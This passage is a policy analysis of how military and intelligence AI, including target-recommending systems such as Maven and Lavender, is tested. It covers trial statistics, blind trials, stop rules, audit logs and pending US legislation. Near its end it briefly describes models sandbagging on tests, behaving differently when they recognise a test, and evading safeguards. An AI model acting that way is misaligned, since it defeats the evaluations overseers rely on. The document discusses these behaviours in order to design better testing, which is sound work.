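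Commanders then used the system in the war against Iran. In March 2026 The Washington Post reported, citing people familiar with the work, that Maven with Claude built into it had suggested and ranked hundreds of targets. If that is right, a language model had moved from summarising documents to helping decide what to bomb. No independent body appears to have published an evaluation, which would need to cover how many suggestions were valid, how many bad ones officers rejected, and how the results compared with ordinary planning.

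Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat who opposes the war, complained in July that the Defense Department had expanded military AI, including in Iran, while releasing "no meaningful information" about contractual safeguards (Office of Senator Warren, *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, 2026). The department has good reason to withhold some information, such as details of current targeting, which would help Iran. The accuracy of a tank detector on a test range in Arizona is much less sensitive, and DOT&E publishes comparable assessments of missiles and jammers.

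Some of the concrete gains officials describe from AI are in office work. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said AI had sharply cut the time staff spend writing mandatory reports to Congress (Fortune, 2026). Congress required about 1,400 such reports in 2020, up from 500 in 2000. This time saving is real and easy to check, but it is not evidence of how well AI performs at targeting.

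### The case for speed

Officials defend the new approach with an argument about risk. In a November 2025 speech that Military Times quotes, Hegseth said he wanted to take more risk in buying weapons so that troops would face less in operations. A soldier who lacks a tool because it is still in testing is also in danger, and no test report records that danger. The January strategy puts the same point more starkly, holding that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment here means how closely a model's behaviour matches what its users intend.)

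They also point to rivals. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes Michael as saying that "speed defines victory in the AI era". According to NSPM-11, competitors are deploying military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". GAO, which has no stake in the programme, wrote that adversaries are investing heavily in AI.

Competition with other countries is a better reason for spending more on testing than for testing less, since more money could make the same checks faster. Other countries are buying AI, but that doesn't mean it works, and an army gains nothing by quickly fielding bad software.

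A better reason for haste is that models go out of date. GAO's review of ten uses ran from September 2024 to October 2026, and any commercial model in use when it began would have had several successors by the end. A two-year test would therefore evaluate a model that has since been replaced. In December 2025, GAO told the Pentagon that its test policies did not fully match good practice, which includes involving testers early, testing repeatedly and collecting user feedback throughout development, according to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025). These practices make testing faster as well as better.

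Instead of long trials, Hegseth proposes testing systems in use, "gathering feedback within days not years", in the strategy's words, and updating them faster than an enemy can adapt. The best evidence for this approach comes from Ukraine. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that software which steers a drone through its final approach had raised hit rates from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. These figures are estimates from people close to the work, not results from a controlled trial, but an increase that large is unlikely to be an illusion, and an operator can usually see whether the drone hit.

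In the earlier example of a detector that might or might not work, the best policy was to buy it at once, test it during the first year and scrap it if it failed. The strategy, as written, is close to that policy. But the example assumed that somebody compares results with and without the system and that failures are visible, and whether the strategy works depends on both. An analyst who reads a fluent summary of 200 intercepted messages will not notice that it left one out. A strike on a wrongly identified building may look like a success on the day, much as exploding Patriot missiles looked like hits in 1991. Testing systems by using them therefore works far better for drones than for intelligence analysis or choosing targets, but the strategy applies it to all three.

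### Does the arms race lower the bar?

The most developed argument that security claims weaken testing is *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), by Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. The paper begins with the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr, who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found the formal analysis of risk. Starr separated the engineers' job of estimating how dangerous a technology is from society's job of deciding, through its institutions, how much danger to accept in return for the benefits. For nuclear power he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk of everyday life.

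Khlaaf and Myers West argue that because nobody else has set a safety threshold for AI, the companies that build the models and the officials who want them set it themselves, and justify a loose one by the need to stay ahead of China. This is securitization in Wæver's sense, because they present the race as a threat that justifies relaxing a safety rule. Nine months after the paper appeared, Hegseth justified the same trade-off in almost exactly those terms in his sentence about imperfect alignment.

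They also think that borrowed vocabulary hides the change. In older engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific setting. AI companies use the phrase for broad claims about a model, such as that it won't cause a catastrophe. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design for particular conditions, not vehicles in general. By the same reasoning, a high score on a general benchmark can't show that a model is fit to pick targets. A buyer who sees the familiar terms may wrongly believe that a system has passed tests for its intended use.

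Their alternative is a numerical threshold. In one engineering scale they reproduce, a safety function at the lowest level may fail in at most 10 per cent of the cases where it is needed, and at the third level in at most 0.1 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that a system fails less than 10 per cent of the time, testers need 29 trials in a row without a failure, because 0.9^29 is just under 0.05. For 0.1 per cent they need about 3,000. Software can process 3,000 images in minutes, so the 30-day rule doesn't prevent this. Collecting 3,000 realistic images with known answers takes far longer, but an agency could reuse the set to test every new model.

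Parts of the argument are open to doubt. Cold War governments were not always as careful as it suggests. The United States tested nuclear weapons in the open air until 1962, exposing soldiers and people living downwind. This supports the claim that arms races lower safety thresholds, but it makes the Cold War a poor model. Khlaaf and Myers West also reject human performance as a standard for judging AI, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. But when people already do a task, a commander has to choose between the software and a tired analyst, and she needs to know which makes fewer mistakes. Models have also improved so much since April 2025 that the paper's doubts about whether AI can do military work at all are now much weaker, though its point about testing each use separately still holds.

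The paper argues from concepts and official documents, and offers no case in which a lower threshold led to a measured failure. *Governance as a "Blocker"*, a 2026 law article, has the same limit because it examines the rules, not their results. It argues that the January strategy turns oversight "from a baseline into a negotiable exception", and that "any lawful use" contracts move responsibility for managing risk from the supplier to the government. Both may well be right about the direction of change, and together with GAO's findings they show that the checks have weakened. Nobody outside the government can yet tell how much performance has suffered, if at all.

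### Britain, NATO and Israel

Britain has put more emphasis on written rules. Its Ministry of Defence has a directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, and senior officers in charge of responsible AI across the department. Their first report, the UK government's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), describes an advisory panel with members from universities, industry, civil society and defence. Like most of the American rules, JSP 936 is policy rather than law, so ministers could relax it without a vote in Parliament.

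NATO bought a version of Maven for its military headquarters in March 2025. In its announcement, it highlighted that the purchase had taken only six months, one of the fastest in its history, but gave no accuracy figure.

The most specific public account of testing comes from Israel. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, citing six intelligence officers, reported that the army had used a system called Lavender to mark up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. The magazine said that before the army relied on Lavender, staff had checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that the system was right about 90 per cent of the time. Some officers said they spent around 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike. The army denied using AI to identify terrorists. It said that Lavender is a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts must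 examine each target independently.

If the account is accurate, the army estimated what share of its software's flags were correct, which the NSA's courier analysts did not do in the leaked slides. A random sample of that size gives a fair estimate, within about four percentage points. But 10 per cent of 37,000 is 3,700 people wrongly marked, and accepting that number was the kind of decision about risk that Starr wanted society to make. Staff also checked the software's answers against their own judgement of who belonged to Hamas, not an independent source, so any mistake the software had learned from them would have counted as correct.

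## What kind of evaluation would suit military and intelligence AI?

A hand check of several hundred names, like the one +972 described, gives an error rate for one version of one system doing one job. Many of the models that armed forces and intelligence agencies now buy do hundreds of jobs, and suppliers replace them every few months.

Comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, according to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). Engineers can test an aircraft at a few points and estimate what happens in between, because its performance usually changes smoothly with speed and height, and they know from physics to expect abrupt changes near the speed of sound. A trained model, however, may fail at scattered points anywhere in its range of inputs, and no theory predicts where. The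 department therefore advises testers to measure average and worst-case performance separately.

General-purpose models are even harder to evaluate, because people use them for tasks nobody trained them to do. ChatGPT's developers, for instance, did not expect it to write computer programs as well as it did. Testers have to find out which tasks a model is reliable for and how well it does each one. In February 2025 the department described the testing of generative AI, which produces text or images on request, as "still in its infancy".

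How well an AI system works also depends on its users. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026), a proposal for testing AI in civilian organisations, points out that a manager can't tell from an error rate whether staff will notice the errors or copy them into other documents. Fluent writing probably makes errors harder to notice, so a test of the model alone can overstate how well an analyst will do with it.

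### How many trials a tank detector needs

If a commander wants to be 95 per cent confident that a target recogniser is right at least 95 per cent of the time, testers need 59 trials without an error, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. This is the same calculation used earlier for failure rates.

A recogniser that works in desert may fail in forest. Testers need 295 trials in total to reach the same confidence for each of five kinds of terrain. If the supplier then delivers a new version, testers can't assume that the old results still hold, so they have to run the trials again.

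If a test range can run ten trials a day, moving the vehicles and flying a new route each time, 295 trials take the full 30 days that the Pentagon's January strategy allows for getting a new model to users.

Allowing no errors would also reject many good systems. A recogniser that is right 99 per cent of the time would have only a 55 per cent chance of completing 59 trials without an error, and a 5 per cent chance of doing so on all five terrains. Testers can allow a few errors and keep the same confidence if they run more trials.

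| Errors allowed on each terrain | Trials on each terrain | Trials on five terrains | Days needed at ten trials a day | Chance that a recogniser right 99% of the time passes on all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 295 | 30 | 5% |
| 1 | 93 | 465 | 47 | 26% |
| 2 | 124 | 620 | 62 | 50% |
| 4 | 181 | 905 | 91 | 83% |

These counts are reliable only if the trials resemble the scenes in which the recogniser will be used. If no trial includes snow, a perfect score doesn't show whether the recogniser works in snow. Testers also need a separate count for scenes without a tank, because a recogniser that calls every lorry a tank would pass a test made up only of tanks.

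### What automated testing can shorten

An agency that has collected and labelled 295 images can test a new version of an AI system on the day it arrives. Computers can also search for failures by changing an image slightly, checking the system's answer and using it to choose the next change. The Department of Defense recommends this method for finding worst cases, though the existing tools need a simulation that experts have judged realistic.

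Collecting the images is the slow part, because somebody has to fly over the first snow of the winter or photograph the enemy's latest decoy. Hundreds of frames from one flight don't help much, because a recogniser that gets the first frame right will probably get the rest right too. Even a good set of images becomes less useful as more models are tested on it. In the earlier example of eight suppliers, testers would receive 24 new models a year. If each were right exactly 95 per cent of the time, about one of the 24 would get all 59 images right by luck. Testers therefore have to keep the images secret from suppliers and replace some of them regularly.

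After each update, an agency could run the old and new versions on the stored images, then repeat flight trials only for the kinds of scene where their outputs differ. This would make the 30-day deadline more realistic for small updates, but it would miss changes in conditions that the stored images don't show.

Trials with people take longest, because analysts need time to get used to a tool before anyone can measure whether they trust it too much.

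### Evaluators from outside the programme

An agency could give a few outside experts security clearances and access to the model, and have them report to someone other than the officials who bought it. *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged the Trump administration in October 2026 to require independent testing of AI models. The senators were concerned mainly with security threats from advanced models, not with whether the technology the military buys works.

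Governments have tried this design more than any other. Examples include the Pentagon's operational test office and Anderson's review of British bulk powers, which shows that secrecy doesn't rule out outside review. But the agencies supplied Anderson's cases, and the defence secretary was able to halve the test office's staff. An evaluator of AI would need the right to choose its own cases and, ideally, a budget that the department it evaluates can't cut.

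The main cost is staff. Few experts understand both AI models and intelligence work, and many of them have worked for the agencies or their suppliers. Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year by shrinking the test office, which gives a rough idea of what independent weapons testing costs. An office that evaluated only AI would presumably cost less.

Hegseth objects that outside testers duplicate work and slow deliveries. That complaint is fair for a tool that drafts routine reports, but weaker for software that recommends targets, where a month's delay may do less harm than a wrong strike. Using outside evaluators also means more people know the secrets. And unless the contract guarantees them access, they could face the problem Air Force officials described to GAO, when suppliers would not reveal enough about their models.

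### Blind trials against the existing method

In a blind trial, two groups of analysts would work on the same past cases, one with the AI and the other with the current method. Judges would score the results without knowing which group had produced them. The analysts would know whether they had the AI, but nobody running the session should know the answers, because operators who knew the answers made the fake bomb detectors seem to work.

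Schwartz and Waters propose something similar for civilian AI, though without a comparison group. Large panels of people would do realistic tasks with commercial products and report how they used the products, worked around them or gave up on them. Schwartz and Waters cite a field study of a workplace where generative AI gave staff more work and more interruptions instead of freeing their time. A department that judged the tool by how much people used it, as the Pentagon plans to do, could have mistaken this result for success.

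The number of cases a trial needs depends on the smallest improvement the agency wants to detect. If analysts now get 80 per cent of cases right and the AI raises that to 90 per cent, a trial needs about 200 cases in each group for a four-in-five chance of a statistically significant result. If the AI raises it only to 85 per cent, the trial needs about 900 in each group. Thirty analysts who each finish four cases a day could complete all 1,800 in three weeks.

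A commander at war might reasonably refuse to spare 30 analysts. Past cases also differ from future ones, and a model may have learned the answers to some past cases from news reports in its training data. An agency can reduce this last problem by using cases that never became public.

Blind trials of the bomb detectors produced clear results cheaply, but nobody seems to have published a blind trial of an AI system used to select targets or analyze intelligence.

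### Staged fielding with a stop rule

An agency can also introduce a system in steps and decide beforehand what result would make it stop. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (Pistillo and Stix, 2025), a memo from Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, sets out a version of this for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Testers would first give the model unclassified information, few permissions and tasks where a mistake does little harm. They would gradually move it to more sensitive work, and return it to controlled testing if it behaved worryingly. Before the tests began, the agency would write down the results it expected, then compare them with what happened.

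Pistillo and Stix would also tie payment to test results. The Pentagon often buys AI through flexible agreements called other transactions, in which it pays first for a prototype and then for production. It could make the production contract depend on those results without waiting for new rules.

They also argue that no existing test can guarantee that a model is reliable. They compare testing to a background check, which can turn up reasons to distrust someone but can't prove that the person is trustworthy. They want testers to look for behaviours such as sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test to hide what it can do. This matters more for AI agents than for tank detectors. The 59-trial calculation assumes that a system behaves in the test as it will in the field, but a model that recognises a test may behave differently. Apollo does this kind of testing, so it would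 probably benefit if agencies took the advice. But the case for setting pass marks in advance doesn't depend on how common deceptive models are.

Under a simple stop rule, a unit could check a recogniser's first 20 detections against another source and stop using it at the third error. This rule would reject about 96 per cent of recognisers that are right only 70 per cent of the time, and wrongly reject about 8 per cent of those that are right 95 per cent of the time. Somebody has to make the checks, which is hardest in combat.

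Other advisers have recommended continued testing without the stop rule. In its *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024), the Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts that advises the defence secretary, recommended that testing continue into training and operations, because much of what the military learns about a system comes after the formal tests end. The board also concluded that test methods for AI have to develop alongside the technology.

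In December 2025 GAO made 13 recommendations for faster testing of weapons. Besides the early involvement, repeated testing and user feedback mentioned earlier, GAO recommended giving testers digital twins, which are computer models of particular weapons. The Pentagon agreed with seven recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. GAO found some of these practices in the rules for software and urgent purchases, but few in the rules that govern most spending on weapons.

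GAO also questioned whether testing delays weapons. The Pentagon expected 79 major programmes to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first usable version. Programme offices often blame delays on problems found in testing, but GAO traced many of them to unrealistic plans that the tests exposed. If so, cutting tests would hide the problems without making the weapons work sooner.

Defenders of rapid fielding can object that an enemy may attack while a useful system is still in its low-risk stage. A model that does well on low-risk tasks may also fail on harder ones. These are good reasons to move quickly between stages in wartime, but not to drop the stop rule, because a system that fails doesn't protect anyone.

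Stop rules have worked best when money depended on them. Congress kept the radiation portals out of full production by withholding funding, while the loose limit on early production of the F-35 fighter did little to restrain it.

### Logs for review after use

An AI system can record each request, the model version, its output and what the officer did next. A reviewer could then draw a random sample of these records instead of relying on cases the agency picked. If about one in ten target recommendations were wrong, the reviewer could estimate the error rate from a sample of 300 to within about three and a half percentage points.

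In June 2026, U.S. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, which would require such logs for the riskiest military uses of AI, along with continuous monitoring after deployment. In November, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on another proposal, prompted by a series of technology outages. Such a board would struggle to investigate an AI failure without logs.

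Storing the software's recommendations costs little, but it is harder to check whether they were right. Someone has to establish what was in a targeted building, perhaps months after the strike. A reviewer who relies on the same intelligence the software used will repeat its mistakes. A log of every target and source would also be valuable to foreign spies, so agencies would have to protect it as carefully as the intelligence itself.

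The dispute over how many Scuds the Patriot missiles hit remains unsettled for lack of records. American commanders had feared that recorders would shut the system down. Designers of AI systems can remove that worry by building logging into the software and testing both together.

### Expiry dates

Approval for an AI system can expire on a fixed date unless its supporters make the case for it again. Officials would then have to justify keeping the system, whereas normally critics have to justify stopping it. This would partly offset officials' fear of being blamed for withdrawing a security measure.

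Gillibrand's bill would ban most autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without further human action, with exceptions such as defending bases against incoming attacks. The Pentagon could ask Congress to approve a particular weapon outside the exceptions, and that approval would expire after three years. To renew it, the defence secretary would have to certify that the system had stayed within its approved limits, but not that it had hit the right targets. Because the supplier may replace the software several times a year, an approval that expired after each major update would suit AI better than a three-year one.

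Surveillance law suggests that an expiry date helps only if somebody has to produce evidence of results. The American surveillance court repeatedly approved the phone-records programme, but its released opinions did not consider whether the programme worked. Congress let the legal authority for the successor programme lapse only after the NSA had stopped using it and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board had reported how little it produced.

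Renewals also take staff time. If the Pentagon had to justify each of its 378 reported uses of AI every year, officials would have to prepare more than seven cases a week, and they would probably start copying last year's text. It would be better to limit expiry dates to uses that can get someone killed or detained. An approval might still expire during a war, so the law would need to allow short extensions.

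### What the Senate is considering

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Gillibrand, a Democrat, have proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026, which covers companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. The bill would give the defence secretary 180 days to write reporting rules for them (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

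The companies would have to tell the Pentagon who has access to their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and what security measures protect them. They would also have to disclose past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted without instructions, and certify at least every 90 days that all this information was still accurate. They would have 72 hours to report a security incident, such as stolen weights, and seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour by a model.

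These duties would give the Pentagon some of the information that suppliers now withhold. But they mostly concern espionage and security, and the reported provisions do not require anyone to test how well a model does its military job. Even if suppliers complied fully, the Pentagon might still not know, for example, how often a model misses a tank.

The bill was still only a proposal on 8 October 2026, and there seem to be no reports of a vote since. Its ideas may instead become law through the annual defence bill. In Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*, Banks says he worked on reporting rules for AI contractors in that bill. An amendment the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) published in June would have the Pentagon issue voluntary guidance for AI contractors within 180 days and assess the risks within a year. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO,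 2026), a watchdog group, reported in September that the House had passed its version of the defence bill by 216 votes to 212, that the Senate had failed to bring its version to the floor, and that negotiators from the two chambers were about to start on a joint text.

Gillibrand's June bill goes much further on testing. Before using AI to support lethal targeting, for example, the Pentagon would have to test the system in realistic conditions, and against an adversary's countermeasures where feasible. It would also have to record the system's known limitations and ways of failing. An official at least as senior as an under secretary would have to approve the use in writing. The Pentagon would have to notify Congress 15 days before first using each category of such AI, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances.

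Because these duties would be in a statute, the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board could not waive them. But the approving official would still work for the department that wants the system, and would have considerable discretion because the tests need only be done "as appropriate to the application". Gillibrand introduced the bill on 2 June, and it went to the Armed Services Committee (U.S. Senate, *S. 4656*, 2026). It applies only to the Defense Department, so it would cover the NSA but not the CIA.
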